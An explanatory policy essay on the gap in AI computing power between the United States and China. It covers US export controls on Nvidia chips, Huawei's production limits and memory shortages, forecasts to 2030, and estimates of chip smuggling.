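# The "compute gap": how far the US leads China in AI computing power, and whether the lead will last

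## The claim and the export controls behind it

The "compute gap" is the ratio of the AI computing power available to the United States (in some counts, the US and its allies) to that available to China. Compute means the capacity to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Many American researchers, companies and officials think that the gap is large and will last, and that US export controls protect it by denying Chinese firms the best chips and the machines for making them. Critics doubt that the controls will preserve the gap, though most accept that it exists. Some think the controls are building up the Chinese chip industry that Washington wanted to hold back.

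### Chips, machines and units

Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model predicts its data well, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), Janet Egan (2025) cites studies of "scaling laws", which find that performance improves predictably with the amount of arithmetic used in training. Developers have acted on this, and the compute used to train notable models doubles roughly every five and a half months.

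Serving a finished model to its users takes compute too. The amount grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each answer, and "reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Labs also run experiments, which probably take most of the compute that leading labs use to develop models, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank.

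American firms design the best of these chips. Nvidia holds about 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI processors, by Egan's figures, while Google and Amazon design their own chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, does most of the advanced manufacturing. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processors. Lithography machines print the circuits, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. China cannot buy EUV machines and depends on the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technique. China's main chip firms are Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, SMIC, which manufactures processors, and CXMT, which makes memory.

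One chip can do several times the work of another, so analysts convert chips to a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a chip's rated arithmetic speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, and the B300-equivalent does the same with Nvidia's faster 2025 chip, the B300. The Institute for Progress equates 3.67 million B300-equivalents with 13.9 million H100-equivalents, so one B300 counts as about 3.8 H100s. US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). Figures may also describe either the installed base (all the chips a country has at a given date) or the annual flow (the chips it acquires in one year). When sales are growing fast, the two can give very different gaps.

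### The argument in five steps

1. More compute produces more capable models, and lets a country run more copies of them.
2. A few firms in the United States and allied countries control the best chips and the best chipmaking tools.
3. Export controls deny those chips and tools to Chinese firms.
4. China cannot replace them soon with products of its own.
5. So the lead lasts, and it may compound as AI systems help to build their successors.

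Few dispute that Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate their markets. The link between compute and capability is weaker than it looks because, as Egan also reports, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. A Chinese lab can therefore reach last year's level with far fewer chips, and a lead in compute produces a lead in models only while the frontier keeps advancing. Egan responds that advancing the frontier still takes ever more compute.

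Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, contains the fullest version of the compounding argument. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and the cycle speeds up as models do more of the research. Even if this is right, the better algorithms may not stay with the lab that found them. Egan concedes that algorithms and data spread quickly, and therefore prefers to control compute, a physical good with a narrow supply chain.

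### The rules, and what Nvidia sold under them

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | licence needed from August 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | licence needed from August 2022 |
| A800, H800 | as the A100 and H100, with slower links between chips | on sale until the rule of October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | on sale from early 2024; licence needed from April 2025 |
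| H200 | about 15,800 | presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |

The US government restricted chipmaking tools before it restricted chips. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, dates the limits on EUV machines to 2018 in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), and Egan dates wider controls on chipmaking equipment to 2019. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia said in a statement, reproduced by Gamers Nexus, that it would try to meet Chinese orders with "alternative products".

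The general rule came on 7 October 2022 from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation and surveillance. It did not cite winning market share for American AI, which is prominent in later arguments for the controls.

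The rule's new chip controls covered only chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the resulting chips as the A800 and H800. Heim calls this loophole a specification error and credits those chips with enabling the rise of the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the loophole a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the new rule dropped the link-speed test and relied on total performance and performance per unit of chip area. The rule also added destinations beyond China. Nvidia's finance chief told investors that China had shrunk to a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data-centre revenue; Fortune (2024) compared that with an earlier share of as much as a quarter. By then Nvidia had another chip ready,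 the H20, to fill the gap left by the H800, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*.

### Why the H20 passed

The formula for a chip's score is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. Manufacturers often advertise "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because they assume the chip can skip zeros, but the rule counts only "dense" speeds.

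- **H100:** Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preparing a China-focused variant of its B200 Blackwell AI GPU* gives 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a sparse figure. Half of that is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.
- **H20:** Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives 148 trillion at 16 bits, already dense, and 148 × 16 = 2,368. The 8-bit speed of 296 trillion leads to the same score.

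The legal text stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), with the same thresholds that Export Compliance Daily reported when the 2023 rule came out. "Performance density" is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. A data-centre chip comes under control if it meets any one of these tests:

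- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The H100 exceeds the first limit, with more than three times the permitted score. The H20 scores 2,368, which is 32 points, or just over 1 percent, below the 2,400 limit. Its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit by a somewhat wider margin. Analysts at SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". The H20's density is low because Nvidia kept the H100's very large die (2,368 divided by 2.9 implies about 817 square millimetres) but offered only 15 percent of the H100's rated arithmetic performance.

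They also found the H20 over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. The H20 can do much less arithmetic, but a chip serving a model often spends its time waiting for memory, and the H20's memory is fast. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* used the same comparison to urge BIS to block the chip. TPP doesn't account for memory speed, and neither do estimates of the gap in H100-equivalents, so a stock of H20s would be more useful to a Chinese company serving users than those estimates suggest.

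### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of HBM itself, setting a limit on memory bandwidth per square millimetre. Heim writes that news of the plan had leaked in July and that Chinese firms then stockpiled enough HBM for the next few years. BIS already knew of this risk in 2023, when it defended issuing its first rule abruptly by saying that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up.

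In January 2025, the US imposed stricter checks on chip manufacturers, after TSMC had unwittingly made Huawei's processors through a proxy company. It also capped compute exports worldwide, but the Trump administration later rescinded those caps. The controls only partly covered deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. According to the Institute for Progress, most Chinese buyers could still order an older ASML immersion DUV machine capable of making 7-nanometre processors in October 2025. The institute wanted the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ban all such sales.

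On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). By August the government had reversed its policy, and Nvidia had agreed to pay it 15 percent of revenue from H20 sales in China (Daily Sabah, *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*). Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20.

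On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a 25 percent fee, as the legal news service JD Supra recounts. The implementing rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. It left the thresholds alone, so the H200 still needs a licence. What changed was the treatment of applications: BIS now judges them case by case, where it used to presume refusal, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same processor die as the H100 and about the same score, which is 6.7 times that of the H20. (The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* put the ratio at "almost 6x".)

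The licence conditions are fairly demanding on paper. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delays, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own users. The total computing power of a given chip exported to China may not exceed half of that shipped to users in the United States since the chip's launch. This cap applies to each chip separately and is not tied to the overall gap. Licences did not bring quick sales. The first H200s reached China only in the summer of 2026, and The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) put them at under one percent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue.

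### Four versions of the claim

Egan's version, in July 2025, was that the gap in AI capability between the two countries should widen if technical trends held and the controls bit harder. But Egan also warned that the American lead "may be short-lived", citing power shortages at home, Chinese investment and allies who resent the controls. Egan's remedy joins stricter enforcement with generous supply of less-than-frontier compute to friendly countries. (CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the argument is Egan's own.)

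The Institute for Progress argues that the lead depends largely on policy. It estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if China got no American chips, and less than four times as much if Nvidia could freely sell China the B30A, a chip with half the B300's performance.

Heim makes the most modest claim about models. In April 2025, Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, but thought this mattered less than people supposed. Training one flagship model takes only a fraction of a country's chips, so a strong Chinese model doesn't contradict Heim's argument. The shortage of chips limits how many companies can compete, how many experiments they can run, and how many "AI workers" the economy can employ.

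In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in model capability if they acted at once against chip smuggling, remote access and distillation. Remote access means renting computing power over a network from chips in another country, and distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic said the lead at that point was "at least several months", and it blames these loopholes for the lead not being longer. It may well be right, but this explanation makes its claim about export controls hard to test, since a wide gap would count as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as proof that they are being evaded.

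Anthropic and Egan want the US to lead for much the same reasons, which are security and market share. On security, Anthropic says a Chinese lab might have been first to build a model like its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. In the company's hopeful scenario, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Market share matters because data centres are expensive to replace, so early suppliers tend to stay. Egan cites Huawei as a precedent, since it still makes 30 percent of the world's telecommunications equipment after years of American campaigning against it.

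The lead is also supposed to let labs slow development for the sake of safety. Anthropic argues that a close race would push labs to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. This is plausible, though a lead only makes caution easier. In the same hopeful scenario, the American labs keep releasing much stronger models and the lead keeps growing.

### The case against, and who has money in it

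Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and sacrifice the leverage the US gains when Chinese developers depend on American chips. This concern dates from the start of the controls. The public comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recorded on the 2022 rule include a warning, passed on by a member of Congress, that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. By January 2026, part of the argument had become policy. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a statement that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

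Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before 2022 and will reserve part of its market for Huawei whatever Washington does. The two sides disagree mainly about what limits Chinese chipmakers. If they already sell every chip they can make, as the Institute for Progress believes, Nvidia's sales only add to China's compute. If they lack customers, and the revenue and software that customers bring, Nvidia's sales also slow the chipmakers' progress.

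Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and needs the same scarce chips that Chinese buyers would bid for. Nvidia sells those chips and has warned that it could miss a $50 billion market in China, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, funded Egan's report. The US government now earns a 25 percent fee on the sales it licenses.

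## How large the gap is and whether Chinese chipmaking can close it

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 14 percent, and one count of chips puts the American lead at only three to one. The estimates mostly agree once you account for the different things they measure.

### Four ways of counting

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that companies own, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |
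| Compute by location, counting from 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute that Chinese firms can use, including rented chips | no figure | 2.8 million H100e, about 14% |
| Number of chips, forecast for the end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch, a research group, estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. It assigns each chip to its owner rather than its user, so OpenAI's compute counts under Microsoft and other cloud companies. On this measure, all Chinese companies together hold less compute than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and chips from every Chinese designer except Huawei.

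China's share of computing power is larger when measured by where the chips are located. Epoch AI's estimate of this share, published in October 2026 and listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it, since many large systems are for rent.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese firms can use 2.8 million H100e, including smuggled and rented chips. The 90 percent range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. Another ChinaTalk author got nearly the same total by estimating how much compute China's models need for training and serving.

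The three shares are consistent with each other. ChinaTalk counts 0.46 million H100e of legally bought foreign chips and 0.70 million from Huawei. Together these are 6 percent of the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading designers have sold worldwide, close to Epoch's ownership figure. Chips from smaller Chinese designers and smuggled chips bring the total to 1.8 million, or 9 percent, close to the share by location. Adding rented chips raises the share to 14 percent. ChinaTalk took much of its data from Epoch, so the match doesn't independently confirm the figures. According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit arithmetic, which is a guess, it equals 1.6 million H100s.

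The three-to-one ratio comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The paper counts all chips equally, regardless of speed, and 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s or similar models. Each of these does 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic, so together they equal less than 0.3 million H100e. CSIS acknowledges that the gap in compute is wider than the gap in chips. Its forecast for China was probably also too high, because it includes 790,000 A800s and H800s, while ChinaTalk later counted about 240,000.

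All four counts describe an installed base. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the latest twelve months of sales make up 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). Next year's gap therefore depends mostly on how much computing power each country adds in a year, and China is much further behind on that measure.

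### Huawei against Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI has compared what the two countries' leading designers will produce this year. The calculation is:

output = number of chips × speed per chip

- **Huawei:** 1.5 million × 0.59 = 0.88 million H100e
- **Nvidia:** 5.9 million × 3.9 = 23 million H100e

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is between six and seven times as fast, so its output of computing power is about 26 times Huawei's. Nvidia will produce more compute in 2026 than the worldwide total of 20 million H100e given above. But Nvidia sells to the whole world, and each country has other chip designers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, thinks that counting those designers would widen the American lead. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he puts the computing power of Google's chips for 2025 at 34 percent of Nvidia's,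 and that of chips from Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, at 12 percent of Huawei's.

On paper, Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. It is slower than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, which is about 0.77 times as fast as an H100.

Rated speed doesn't account for memory, where the H20 is strong and Huawei is closer to Nvidia. The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM, moves 4 terabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B300, while the B300 does almost seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch assumes the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, which would give them equal bandwidth per dollar. But half of Huawei's chips this year are the cheaper 950PR, which moves only 1.6 terabytes a second.

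Nvidia has a software advantage over Huawei. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia has refined its CUDA tools for some fifteen years, while developers often call Huawei's equivalent, CANN, unstable and badly documented. DeepSeek's engineers got about 60 percent of an H100's performance from Huawei's 910C, compared with 76 percent based on the data sheets. Nvidia's advantage may be shrinking. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is plausible.

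Huawei is strongest at joining many chips into one system. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 in a single rack. In both, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. The 8,192-chip successor to CloudMatrix can't do this. Data travelling between its distant chips passes through shared links that may become congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps traffic local. Epoch thinks such systems could narrow the real gap, but sees too little evidence from working installations to say by how much. A larger system only gets more out of each chip, and even if linking doubled the useful work of every Ascend chip, Nvidia's output would still be 13 times Huawei's.

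### What limits Chinese production

SMIC has only DUV lithography machines. To print finer patterns than one exposure allows, it splits each pattern over several exposures, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in volume production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch expects this twofold difference to last until 2030. Huawei concedes that the Chinese mainland will lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

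Yield, the share of dies that work, is the next difficulty. Blablová and Rahman cite yields below 50 percent for SMIC's 7-nanometre process and 90 percent for TSMC's. Large dies suffer most, because each extra square millimetre is another chance of a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

If 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, then at the same defect density 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work. This probably explains the Ascend 950's drop in speed. Huawei cut the chip's two dies from about 665 to about 400 mm² each, which on the same assumption raises the share of dies that work from 18 to 35 percent. McGuire read the drop in speed as a sign of manufacturing trouble, which is compatible with this explanation.

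Yet the tightest constraint is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than SMIC's output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that 20,000 of SMIC's 45,000 advanced wafers a month would yield millions of Ascend dies. But it estimated that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips.

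Foreign parts have filled the gap so far. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made for orders Huawei placed through its proxy, a Chinese firm called Sophgo. A 910C needs two dies, so these are enough for 1.45 million chips, or 1.1 million H100e. (Heim's estimate for RAND was about 1 million.) ChinaTalk lists only 0.9 million H100e of compute as home-made, so much of that compute probably uses dies made in Taiwan. The memory came largely from South Korea. Chinese buyers stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM before the controls on it took effect, and Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement.

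Both stocks are running out. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to last until about mid-2026, and Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up the foreign memory this year. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch's estimate for 2026, 430,000 use HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by 2025, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 are 950PRs, which use no HBM.

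Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing scarce components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of the company, admits that it can hardly meet demand even within China, as SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) reports. This is fairly strong evidence that Chinese chipmakers, for now, lack parts rather than buyers, a point on which supporters and critics of the controls disagree.

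### Projections to 2030

Epoch estimates that by 2028 Nvidia could produce nearly 100 million H100e a year, and Huawei about 1 million if it has only Chinese HBM. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would rise from about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028. Epoch's summary compares the 1 percent with "less than 4 percent" in 2026, but that earlier figure also includes chips with foreign memory and chips without HBM.

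| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total output | about 200× | about 100× |

China's memory shortage eases quickly in this model, as CXMT goes from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, but the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips themselves grows. Smuggling would help Huawei but still leave it far behind. Even if China had ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, Huawei's output would rise to only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

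The only estimate for 2030 is a rough calculation. If China's memory makers reach 2 million wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100e. That would be a huge increase but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia could produce in 2028.

### The case that China will catch up

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that China is "right behind us". Liao makes the best argument for this view in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, accepting that Huawei's chips are worse but arguing that China doesn't need equally good chips if it can combine the ones it has into larger systems with faster links and better software. The Straits Times reports that Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, agrees that "the effective gap is narrowing". Better systems do get more out of each chip, but they can't make up for Huawei's shortage of chips.

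Huawei is also moving faster than it had planned. It will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026), three quarters early (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The chip's memory will run at 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times the speed of the 950's (ServerNews, *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*, 2026). That is faster than Nvidia's B300 but slower than its Rubin, which reaches 22 terabytes a second. But Huawei has cut the linked system planned for the 960 from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts quoted by SETN attribute to the shortage of HBM and production capacity. Epoch estimates from the two companies' roadmaps that Huawei's first chip to come near Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 will arrive in late 2028.

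In the longer run, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, its name for stacking two or more layers of processor circuitry. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area without having to print smaller features, and it shortens some of the wires between them. The company reports a 54 percent gain in density on its 2026 phone chip and hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers, and China has decades of experience in chip packaging. Huawei is practising on phones, where volumes are large. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) reports that the company is already testing the 2027 model.

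Large AI chips will be much harder to stack than phone chips. A stack works only if both dies work. With the yields above, about half of stacked phone chips would work (0.7 × 0.7), but only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. Epoch expects the first folded Ascend in 2030, two years after Nvidia starts stacking much denser layers from TSMC.

A Chinese EUV machine would matter more than any of this. When CSIS described Huawei's plans, the company was reportedly testing a prototype and was aiming for 5-nanometre chips by 2026 and volume production in 2027. It seems to have missed the first target, since SMIC's best mass-production process is still 7-nanometre. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early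 2030s, or in the late 2030s if Washington enforces its controls strictly.

By then China may also have an advantage in electricity. In a LessWrong discussion of Huawei's paper *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, because it might master EUV just as American data centres run short of power. This seems the most serious argument against a lasting lead, and it comes from people who expect the lead to hold until then. Electricity is less likely to be decisive before 2030, because China can use its plentiful supply to run inefficient chips only if it has the chips.

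### How earlier forecasts turned out

Outsiders have repeatedly underestimated how many chips Huawei can make. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In December McGuire took 400,000 as the middle case for Huawei and called 800,000 a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch has since put the number at 800,000. (Patel and colleagues had in fact published 805,000 three months before McGuire wrote.)

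McGuire's conclusion holds despite the error, because the gap is so wide that a twofold mistake in the number of Huawei's chips barely matters. Even with the aggressive numbers, Huawei would have had about 5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is slightly under 4 percent.

Patel and colleagues made a different mistake. They predicted that without smuggled memory Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, and they dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading models. They were about right on chips with HBM, of which Epoch expects 750,000 this year, but Huawei designed a chip around the slower memory and doubled its total. Optimists about China have also been wrong. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman thought Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory bandwidth within a generation, but the next generation has half the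 bandwidth of Nvidia's.

### Controls or spending

Some of the gap would exist without any export controls, because American companies spent about four times as much on AI chips in 2025 as Chinese companies did. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls also make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. Together, the two factors give a gap of 4 × 1.6, or 6.4 to 1. If the controls were abolished and budgets stayed the same, the gap would still be 4 to 1.

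That calculation treats budgets as independent of the controls, but they probably aren't. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, according to McGuire, and Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire says this is because Chinese companies can't get the chips to fill more data centres. China's large share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls suggests that Chinese buyers were willing to spend when they could get chips.

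The effect on China's own chipmaking is clearer. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough HBM. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, more than four times what Epoch now expects but still only a sixth of Nvidia's output.

Chinese firms also earn less. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, and would struggle to match American budgets even if they could buy any chip. The shortage of compute may itself be reducing their income. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek served its R1 model slowly to save chips.

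## Smuggled, licensed and rented American chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can use 2.8 million H100e of compute. More than half of this comes from American chips that were smuggled into China (0.45 million) or are rented in data centres abroad (1.03 million), though these two figures are the least certain in the estimate. Nvidia's licensed sales to China are a third source, which supplied much less in 2026.

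### Estimating a trade that nobody records

Researchers can estimate how many chips are smuggled by using data on sellers or known smuggling cases. In the CNAS paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Their median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

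The range is so wide because the number of chips per seller is so uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses the CNAS inputs of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, a factor of four, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller, a factor of nearly sixty. The geometric midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives about 117,000 chips. For comparison, Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and brokers can advertise chips they don't have.

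Epoch adds a count from the other end of the trade. It lists twelve public allegations that chips left the legitimate supply chain in 2024 and 2025, and these add up to about 282,000 H100e. It then discounts that figure, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. Finally it divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that journalists and authorities discover:

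total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch's middle value for the detection rate is 25 percent, which it chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median for the total is 530,000 H100e, so the known chips must come to roughly 130,000 after the discounts. Here is what happens if you keep that number and change only the detection rate, using the ends of Epoch's range:

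| Detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

That covers most of Epoch's 90 percent range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. A footnote in the same report puts the upper end of the detection rate at 60 percent, which would raise the lowest total to about 220,000. The estimate depends largely on the detection rate, which is an educated guess.

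Epoch's version of the seller method gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch combines the two methods into a final estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Combining them narrows the range, which would be justified if the two methods' errors were independent. But some of the same chips probably appear in both counts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than Epoch's range suggests.

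The similar results from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch do little to confirm one another, because all three use the CNAS seller model. A single new case raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

### Supermicro, Megaspeed and the customs records

That case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company, and Epoch counts those servers as about 141,000 H100e. Epoch's other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to the Bloomberg investigation on which Epoch relies, but Nvidia's inspection found only about 86,000. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e.

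These two cases make up nine tenths of Epoch's list, and both are still allegations. Prosecutors say that most of the Supermicro servers went to China, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them there. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that the company denies wrongdoing, and Epoch says it is possible that none of the company's missing chips ended up in China. Another case has much firmer evidence, a plea deal, but it covers just 1,776 H100s.

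In SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. A server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to the Institute for Progress, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s, ignoring cooling. That is nearly twice Epoch's median, though SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of another year. The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from private data that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders can't check it.

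As evidence, Nanos and colleagues cite customs statistics, which can be checked. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. The two figures are not directly comparable, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China may freely buy. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both points.

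The value of servers shipped to China from Malaysia and Indonesia is fairly good evidence that restricted chips reached China in large numbers. The servers were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and the average rose sharply in 2026. An eight-chip H200 server cost $400,000 to $500,000 in 2025, while the legal H20 version cost about $150,000. Licensed H200s probably don't explain these prices, because Nvidia sent those through the United States. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. These figures can't establish a total, because an average price doesn't show which servers held AI chips.

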